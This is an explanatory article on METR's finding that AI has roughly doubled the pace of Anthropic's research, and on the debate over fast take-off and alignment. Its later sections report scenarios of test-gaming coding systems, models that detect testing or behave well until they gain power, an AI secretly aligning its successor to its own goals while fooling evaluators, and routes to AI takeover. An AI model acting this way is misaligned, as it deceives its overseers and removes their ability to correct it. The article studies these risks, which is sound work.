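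METR's access had limits. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant data. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

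### The measured speed-up

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

The interval allows for noise in the scores but not for every choice METR made in analysing them. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. An estimate of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. Drawing also on the secret evidence, METR judges overall that progress is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

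The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The comparison could also be uneven, because outsiders usually learn about other companies' models only after release.

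Including unreleased models noticeably changes the estimate for Anthropic. The company reported a 1.7-times speed-up in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it had data on newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared and that the underlying rate didn't change. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

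The index could overstate or understate progress. Its tasks mostly have answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on more and more of them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that the index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on advanced mathematics. Coding and agentic tasks matter most for the feedback loop, but fast progress on them may not carry over to other work.

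The index may also miss some progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, about a month's progress. But Anthropic found it noticeably better for internal work, and it did much better on a test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic deliberately left out some general skills because it never meant to release the model. If so, a model could speed up research considerably while scoring only slightly higher on the index.

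### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. It guesses that the share is about 80 per cent, with substantial uncertainty. It is confident that the company's training compute hadn't started to grow faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. But it thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. According to The Indian Express, METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time.

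If the pace of research has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore multiplies the pace by about 1.7 rather than doubling it. This matters when comparing estimates, because some compare present progress with past progress and others compare it with what people could do today without AI.

Most of the help comes from AI assisting people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR about "signs of life". So people still run AI research at Anthropic, with AI speeding it up, and fully automated recursive self-improvement has not begun there.

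The size of the effect surprised researchers who study this. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing amounts of compute. Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Some METR staff on the project still disagree with the majority view that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled.

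METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. This counts against the more confident sceptics, who expect a shortage of compute to stop the loop almost at once. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. The four limits also leave out human judgement about which experiments to run, which may be the hardest bottleneck to measure.

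### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, which they did. Bot Mutiny lists some of the redacted material, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

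Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

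That is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method, but a weaker one for withholding the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. A rival would learn little from the rate alone, though the rival could infer that some line of work is succeeding. The growth rate is one of the most useful numbers in the dispute for outsiders, who could use it to calculate Anthropic's return to research instead of relying on an estimate from image recognition.

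Readers can check the index estimate to some extent, but most of the reasons for attributing 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI are redacted, so people who accept that figure are mostly trusting METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to specify. He promised that the company would publish its analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to its safety policy.

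### Why twelvefold productivity is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects than METR measured. In informal Slack polls and interviews, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them around twelve times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount. An engineer might finish a twelve-day task in a day, then wait a week for a training run. She might also use AI to build a dashboard that would have taken two weeks by hand, though she wouldn't have thought it worth that much time.

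People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now only of historical interest, but the gap between what the developers believed and what happened is still a reason to distrust estimates from a Slack poll.

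METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on surveys. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR agreed, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

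The staff survey was a large part of the problem. METR objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then. By November this had become METR's main finding.

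A productivity multiple needs a precise definition before anyone can use it in a model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes one for Anthropic's earlier fourfold figure. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical employees who each got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. Twelvefold productivity would be a far bolder claim under this definition, which probably few people answering a Slack poll had in mind.

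Output is a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done.

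Kwa's conclusion, which some of his colleagues dispute, assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. There is some reason to doubt this. In a test summarized in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic checks. The test used older AI agents than Anthropic now uses, and Anthropic's engineers review the code before merging it. But if AI writes three lines where a person would write one, an eightfold rise in code would mean a much smaller rise in work done.

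### Company measures and their thresholds

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, using the R&D Automation Index it introduced in September 2026. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how they rate Claude's contributions could affect the whole trend.

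If the 26 per cent had taken people 26 per cent of their time and now took none, research would be about 35 per cent faster, because the remaining work would take 74 per cent as long as before. The true effect could be much larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the ones Claude already leads.

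Anthropic's public statements about how much AI speeds up its research changed quickly over the autumn. In its August risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. It also said it had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements well.

A private version of the report, which METR read, put the speed-up closer to the threshold of 2. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but thought the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research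 group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic still hadn't found a sustained doubling when it published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Mowshowitz reports that in that card, the company estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing required before a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

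That threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from its models. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Based on the public evidence, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

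She may be right, but the baseline is debatable. METR measures the doubling against March 2024 to October 2025, and warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If the company had an earlier period of faster sustained progress, twice the 2024–2025 rate could still fall short of the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

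OpenAI measures its progress by the length and difficulty of research tasks. On 6 September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still direct the work and set the priorities. The claim is based on the company's own measurements, and Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

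### Handing over the whole project

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether AI can take a research question and produce a result that experts accept, which none of these figures measures. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves and wrote up their findings. The papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

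The test is demanding because the judges had worked on the same questions and the answers hadn't yet been published, so the agents couldn't copy them. But two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate, and judges may be hard on approaches that differ from their own. Anthropic's newest internal models could also do better. Still, the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic, which is that agents can now take over most of the engineering in a project, but people still have to decide whether the research is any good.

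### A faster pace and a rising pace

A doubled pace of progress leads to foom only if the pace keeps increasing. Suppose AI made a company's researchers ten times as productive overnight and then never improved. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, research effort would rise by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. With a return to research of 1, the company's algorithms would eventually be about 3.2 times as efficient as they would have been without AI's help. Since efficiency usually triples every year, this is a lead of just over one year. Progress would be very fast while the company gained that lead, then return to its old pace. For progress to keep speeding up, AI would have to keep raising researchers' productivity, by about 15 per cent per index point on the estimate of Cunningham and colleagues.

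A pace that stays doubled and one that keeps rising can produce the same progress for the first year, then diverge quickly. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, in the next four years it will make as much progress as it would have made in eight years at the old pace. Suppose instead that the pace doubles again each time the company completes two years' worth of progress. The first two years' worth would take 12 months, the next six months, the next three months and the next six weeks, so the company would make the same eight years' worth in under two years.

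METR's figure of 1.9 is a single rate for the whole period since October 2025, so it can't show by itself whether the pace was still rising at the end. METR cites signs that some growth rates had recently increased further as one reason it might be underestimating the acceleration. This is in a list of caveats that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Most of the data that would help settle this, such as monthly changes in algorithmic efficiency, are in the redacted part.

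### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues in three steps that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in how much work researchers get done.

Cotra starts from the fact that capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If each contributed half of past progress, and training compute keeps growing as before, then algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

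Next, she assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes about four to nine times as much labour, because the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup.

Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining the acceleration takes more and more extra labour. Cotra roughly estimates that today's acceleration, after several months, requires ten times as much labour. She compares this to putting every Anthropic researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. That would be far more useful than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way.

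She considers it a reasonable default that as the models improve, they will speed researchers up more and more, and that each gain will make the next one come sooner. If the acceleration compounds in this way, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She considers METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

How soon such an extrapolation reaches superintelligence depends heavily on how quickly the pace doubles. In the example above, it doubled with every two years' worth of progress, and the endless series of doublings would take 24 months. If it doubled with every year's worth, the steps would take 6 months, 3 months, six weeks and so on, for a total of 12 months. One year of noisy index scores is not enough to tell these two rates apart. The productivity gain reported by staff rose from sixfold to twelvefold in a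 few months, which would favour the faster rate if the reports were reliable.

Cotra's factor of ten is also very sensitive to the size of the acceleration. The following figures assume that algorithms and compute each contributed half of past progress, and don't adjust for ideas getting harder to find. If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the labour factor is only about 2.6. It is 9 if progress is twice as fast, and 25 if it is three times as fast. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true acceleration near either end of this range.

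The equal-weights model is also an assumption, and it could be wrong in a way that helps Cotra's case. If labour and experimental compute were strong complements, no amount of extra labour could have sped up algorithmic progress this much. A real two- to threefold speed-up driven by AI labour would therefore be evidence that compute limits progress less than many sceptics think. But if Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, AI could have multiplied their labour by much less than ten.

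Cotra notes that her estimate agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff. This adds little support, because the polls are weak and her own range is wide. A labour factor of 3 would have agreed about as well with reports from technical workers outside the company.

Compounding is the most doubtful step in the argument. The speed-up so far could be a temporary burst concentrated in coding, or the result of a feedback loop that is still too weak to sustain itself, as Naam argues. Cotra could reply that METR looked for strong diminishing returns and didn't observe any, though METR warned that it might have missed important bottlenecks.

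Superintelligence also requires AI to get better at broad, vaguely specified work, which includes most of what people do in management, politics and science. METR was less sure how the acceleration affected this work than how it affected well-specified tasks. Cotra's date therefore depends on AI improving at this work as the index rises.

More evidence could arrive fairly soon. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees about the same access to its internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This arrangement is separate from the eleven-week assessment, and METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. If the pace were doubling every few months, people with that access would probably notice well before the year was up.

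## Why a fast take-off would make alignment harder

An AI system that became superintelligent within a year could still do what its developers intend. Predicting a fast take-off is different from predicting misalignment, which concerns what the AI tries to do rather than how quickly it becomes more capable. People often conflate the two predictions, partly because the best-known arguments contain both. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes the classic case in three steps: an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment. Someone can accept the first two steps and reject the third, or expect misaligned superintelligence without an explosion.

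| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | The AI obeys its developers, who gain enormous power within months, before laws or rivals can check them | A superintelligence with the wrong goals exists before anyone has worked out how to detect or fix them |
| **Slow** | People have years to adapt, though they can still misuse the AI or fight over it | Systems with the wrong goals spread through companies and armies over years, then take control |

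Even aligned AI could lead to catastrophe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma, because misaligned AI might seize power for itself, while aligned AI gives dangerous people an effective tool.

The two claims affect each other a little. In *Ian Turner's Quick takes*, Turner asks whether an intelligence explosion assumes that alignment is solvable. If it isn't, an AI that builds a more capable successor runs the same risk as people do, since the successor might have different goals and push it aside. A cautious AI might therefore refuse to build one, which would slow take-off. But developers could train a less cautious AI, so this isn't much of a safeguard.

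### Safety research that falls behind

Ord worries that recursive self-improvement would speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Suppose that at the old pace, dangerous AI is six years away and a method for aligning it would take four. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in about seven months and the method is ready in time, after about five. If alignment research becomes only five times as fast, the method takes nearly ten months, which is too late.

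AI agents may find it easier to make progress on capabilities than on alignment, because progress on capabilities is easier to measure. A researcher who wants a more capable model can run a benchmark and see within hours whether an idea helped. Alignment has no equally good score, because a system that behaves well on a test may have good goals or may have learned what the testers want to see.

Human deliberation would also take up a larger share of the available time. In the example where both kinds of research speed up tenfold, the method is ready a little over two months before the danger arrives. If the company's directors and a regulator need three months to understand the method and agree to use it, they finish too late. At the old pace, they would have had two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the same problem with many other decisions, such as what rights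 digital minds should have.

People outside AI companies might not know they needed to hurry. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that companies might concentrate on automating AI research instead of selling products to the wider economy. Progress could then speed up a great deal before most of the world noticed.

AI companies acknowledge the general danger. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's safety policy, in which the company warns that models able to speed up AI progress could lead to "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

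The gap isn't inevitable, since people can choose what to speed up. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which Ord cites on this point, recommends building AI tools that help people anticipate threats and negotiate agreements. An AI negotiator that helped two AI companies agree on a pause in a week would be useful in a take-off lasting months. But such tools have to be built early and people have to be persuaded to trust them, and AI companies earn more from coding agents.

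### Larger jumps between models

Developers learn a great deal from models that fail in minor ways. A company can shut down a badly behaved AI and update it, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares to a car manufacturer recalling a faulty car. Suppose a company releases a model every six months. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the schedule stays the same, each release will be ahead of the last by what used to be five years' progress. The company might go from a model that edits its tests to one that can hide from the company's security team, without seeing the models in between.

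Ord says that larger jumps in capability would remove society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. But the size of a jump depends partly on what companies decide. They could test and release models more often, and Ord lists possible restrictions, including a monthly limit on capability gains and compulsory pauses at set levels. Both approaches take time that a company in a close race may not want to give up.

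More capable systems may also stop producing the minor failures. A misaligned AI that understands its situation could behave well during training and wait until it has more power. But a commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI with a 10 per cent chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects stronger AIs to replace it soon. The attempt would probably fail and give people a very clear warning. A fast take-off might make such attempts more likely, since each system would have only weeks before it was replaced, but it would also leave people less time to act on the warning.

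### Flaws passed to successors

A system that helps to train its successor may pass on its own faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports Jack Clark's example of an alignment technique that is 99.9 per cent accurate, but falls to roughly 95 per cent after 50 generations and 60 per cent after 500. He calculates this by raising 0.999 to the power of 50 or 500. The fall to 95 per cent would take 50 years at one generation a year, but less than a year at one generation a week.

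Clark's calculation assumes that every generation adds the same small error and that nobody ever corrects any of it. A slightly fuller model shows how much depends on correction. Take a coding system that edits the tests on 0.1 per cent of its tasks instead of fixing the program. It writes practice problems for its successor and grades the answers. If m is the percentage of tasks on which a system cheats, then

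m for the next generation = a(1 − d)m + s.

Here a is how strongly the habit carries over. It is 1 if the successor copies the habit exactly, and above 1 if a grader that cheats also rewards cheating. The share of the inherited habit that developers find and train away is d. The last term, s, is the new cheating that each round of training introduces by accident. Suppose a is 1.5 and s is 0.1 percentage points:

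| Share that developers remove | a(1 − d) | Cheating after 10 generations | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.75 | 0.38% of tasks | 0.40% |
| A third | 1 | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| None | 1.5 | 17% | All tasks, from the 15th generation |

The systems and the training method are the same in every row. If developers have six months between generations, they might remove half of the cheating habit, and cheating stays below half a per cent indefinitely. If they have two weeks and remove nothing, cheating takes over. Speed alone can therefore determine whether the fault stays contained. The middle row is close to Clark's figure.

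The model gives a much better outcome if a is below 1. A system that mostly shares its developers' aims, and understands them better than the last one did, might notice the cheating and remove some of it unprompted. With a at 0.5, the cheating settles at 0.2 per cent even if the developers do nothing. Nobody knows whether a would be above or below 1 for systems that do all of AI research, and it could easily differ between faults.

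Correction can also fail while it seems to be working. Suppose tests catch half of a system's cheating, and the developers train that half away. The successor then inherits mainly the cheating that the tests miss. After a few generations, the measured rate of cheating is close to zero, but the true rate may be climbing. Customers would notice if a coding system cheated on 17 per cent of its tasks, so the worrying faults are those that don't show until a system has real power.

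In Ord's more sinister version of this route, a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupts all the systems after it. This would need only one generation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question based on this idea, which the researchers took from *AI 2027*. In one of the answer options, the model aligns its successor to its own values while making the successor appear to evaluators to follow the official specification. The question helps measure a tendency, but a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a model would do in a real training run.

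Deliberate corruption would also require the AI to solve a version of the alignment problem itself, since it would have to make a more capable system share its goals. A company could make this harder by having unrelated models check each other's work and by keeping people in charge of the final training run. In a fast take-off, those checks would be among the first things to slow the company down.

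### A lead that becomes decisive

During a fast take-off, a three-month lead might become a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to overcome everyone else in the world. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Whoever controls the leader's AI wins if it's aligned, but if it's misaligned, there may be no other AI strong enough to stop it.

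The prospect of such an advantage could do harm long before anybody has one, and even if the expected intelligence explosion never happens. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that people who expect one have more reason to think that the first country to build very capable AI will gain a decisive advantage, and so more reason to race. A company that thinks second place is worthless will be reluctant to use up a three-month lead on safety tests.

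However, greater intelligence may not be enough to win quickly. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that intelligence helps most when there are many possible explanations and noisy data, but that in those cases even a very intelligent system has to run experiments, which takes time. This is a problem for any scenario that depends on new physical inventions. If a new material needs three months of testing, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait three months.

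This seems a good reply to stories in which a superintelligence invents molecular machines over a weekend. It is weaker against an AI that breaks into computers, persuades officials or hires people, because none of these needs new physics. An AI could also use weapons that people have already tested.

A takeover could involve several AIs rather than a single dominant one. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that he sees no reason why several systems couldn't take off roughly in parallel. People would then face many superintelligences at once, which might balance each other or find it easier to cooperate with one another than with humans.

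### The case made by Yudkowsky and Soares

The routes described so far make a catastrophe more likely but not certain. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, every person on Earth will die.

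Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that companies train AI models instead of writing them by hand, so nobody sets a model's goals directly or can reliably read them. They expect a system trained to be generally capable to end up with strange goals of its own that merely happened to produce good behaviour in training. Gaining resources and preventing anyone from switching it off would help the system achieve almost any such goal. They conclude that a superintelligence would have reason to remove humanity and would be able to do it.

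People normally solve difficult engineering problems by failing and trying again, but in AI alignment a single failure could kill everyone. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, divides AI development into the time before AI could kill everyone if it preferred to and the time after. In the second period, developers have to rely on methods they could test only in the first.

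Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it becomes powerful to testing a co-worker called Bob before making him dictator of a country. His friends could first make him mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses the role. But Bob knows the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

A company could test a weak AI by tricking it into thinking it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this tests only systems that fall for the trick. If that AI then builds smarter successors, their internal workings will probably be different, so applying the results to them requires an untested theory of how minds change as they grow. Ordinary tests already show signs of trouble, since Clark says that current systems detect when someone is testing them.

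It's also hard to know what to test for. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for the difficulty of predicting what a more capable system will do. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could predict that it would play well but not which moves it would make. If they had known the moves, they could have played as well themselves. Safety researchers can likewise expect a misaligned superintelligence to be good at achieving its goals, but they can't list the methods it would use.

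### Whether this case needs a fast take-off

In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argues that people would get more than one shot at alignment if progress were continuous, even if fairly fast, because each generation of AI would be similar enough to the next for researchers to learn from it. She also complains that the book hardly defends the idea of a fast take-off. She points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there.

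Harms disagrees that the case depends on foom. He says the book's story of how humanity might lose deliberately features AIs that can't improve themselves much until after people have lost control. In his view, gradual progress lets people practise on related and probably easier problems, but they will still have no experience with an AI that really could take over when they face the first one. He compares this to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers may have a lot of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but they still have only one chance to deflect it.

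Collier later conceded, in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that "foom" had been too extreme a word, but she maintained that the book's scenario requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and earlier systems.

Both of them seem partly right. A first critical test will occur at any speed, so Harms is right that the danger doesn't depend on foom. But the chance of passing that test depends heavily on how much practice people get and how closely it resembles the test. Results from the last safe system are likely to carry over if it is 1 per cent less capable than the first dangerous one, but may be worthless if it is a hundred times less capable. A commenter on *The Problem*, a summary of MIRI's views, similarly says that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make it much more complicated to judge whether a takeover is likely.

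Harms imagines Yudkowsky replying that the work done in those years would be relevant but insufficient, because the problem is too hard for this civilisation. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident of that, given that AI would help with the work and people might gain extra time for it. Another commenter asks how anyone can be confident that the work would be enough.

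Claiming that extinction is nearly certain requires proof that practically everything people try will fail, while claiming that the risk is too high to accept requires only that nobody can show alignment work would succeed. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes a similar distinction, calling a takeover plausible but rejecting the argument that it is more than 98 per cent likely.

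### Why alignment might keep up

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that existing alignment methods have usually worked well with improvements in capability, which suggests that they will keep working as AI becomes more capable. Collier gives the example of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist. By the time of her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such openly hostile behaviour was extremely rare.

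This is decent evidence about systems that people can watch and correct. Pope's trend comes from the period before AI could take over, so it can't establish what happens afterwards, and Collier herself doesn't expect the methods that fixed Sydney to be enough for much more capable and independent systems. Trends also become less reliable the further people extend them, and in a fast take-off people would have to extend this one a long way in a few months.

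Believers in automated safety research have a better answer to the problem of speed. They think the same AI labour could work on alignment. *Against racing to AGI* gives two reasons why progress in AI might even be necessary for progress in alignment. More capable systems are more relevant to study, and they can do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety work, and would gain less than it seems to.

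A company would have to rely on alignment research done by AI before it knew whether that AI was trustworthy. This need not be circular if the company can make the AI's labour safe to use without fully trusting it. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, aims to do this through enough control over the AI's motivations and options, which is an easier target than making a superintelligence safe for ever. The plan depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad, and on the company using its AI labour for that research. Early results from automated alignment research are mixed.

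How much all this helps depends partly on how large the explosion is. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year. He sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a much larger explosion, and says that his milder expectation may largely explain why he is more optimistic than some colleagues. He puts the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition. Someone who shared all his other views but expected twenty years of progress in one would probably give a much higher figure.

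### The dangers of a slow take-off

More time also has a drawback, because it lets more people build a dangerous system. Suppose a fast take-off leaves one company with superintelligence, and a slow one leaves ten. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. The extra years would have to cut each company's risk to about half a per cent to bring the total back to 5 per cent. This assumes that one failure is enough to cause a disaster and that the other nine systems can't contain it, though they might be able to.

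A slow take-off can also begin sooner. In the essay that he and Yudkowsky debated line by line, Christiano argues that slower take-off means faster progress, since weaker AI would already be transforming the economy. The first serious disruption would come earlier, but people would have more years between it and superintelligence.

MacAskill leans slightly towards speeding up AI development now for a related reason. He expects an earlier intelligence explosion to last longer, because a shortage of computing power would hold it back, and he expects society to recognize what is happening sooner. He thinks it would have been good if researchers had discovered algorithms as efficient as the human brain at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, since people would then have had to build the computers to run them, and building computers is slower and easier to control than improving software.

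A commenter replied that a slow intelligence explosion starting in 1956 would probably have been a disaster. It would have gathered pace for decades before anyone had thought about alignment, and people might have lost control so gradually that there was no obvious moment to object. A slower take-off helps only if people use the extra time, and in 1956 nobody would have known what to do with it.

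## Who finds the scenario plausible, and why some choose to work on it

How much effort the risks of a fast take-off deserve depends partly on how likely it is, and estimates differ widely. In 2023 the typical machine-learning researcher gave something like a fast take-off a one in ten chance. In November 2026 a team of forecasters expected AI to become able to take over AI research in 2027. The two groups answered different questions and came to the subject for different reasons.

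### What AI researchers say

The largest survey is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. AI Impacts emailed people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. About 15 per cent of those the emails reached, or 2,778 people, answered at least one question in October 2023.

Of these, 299 were asked how likely an argument was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Of the 299, 29 per cent called the argument likely or quite likely, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely. So 53 per cent gave it at least roughly even odds. According to AI Impacts'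 *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the figure was 54 per cent in 2022 and 51 per cent in 2016, so it had hardly changed over seven years of rapid progress that included the release of ChatGPT.

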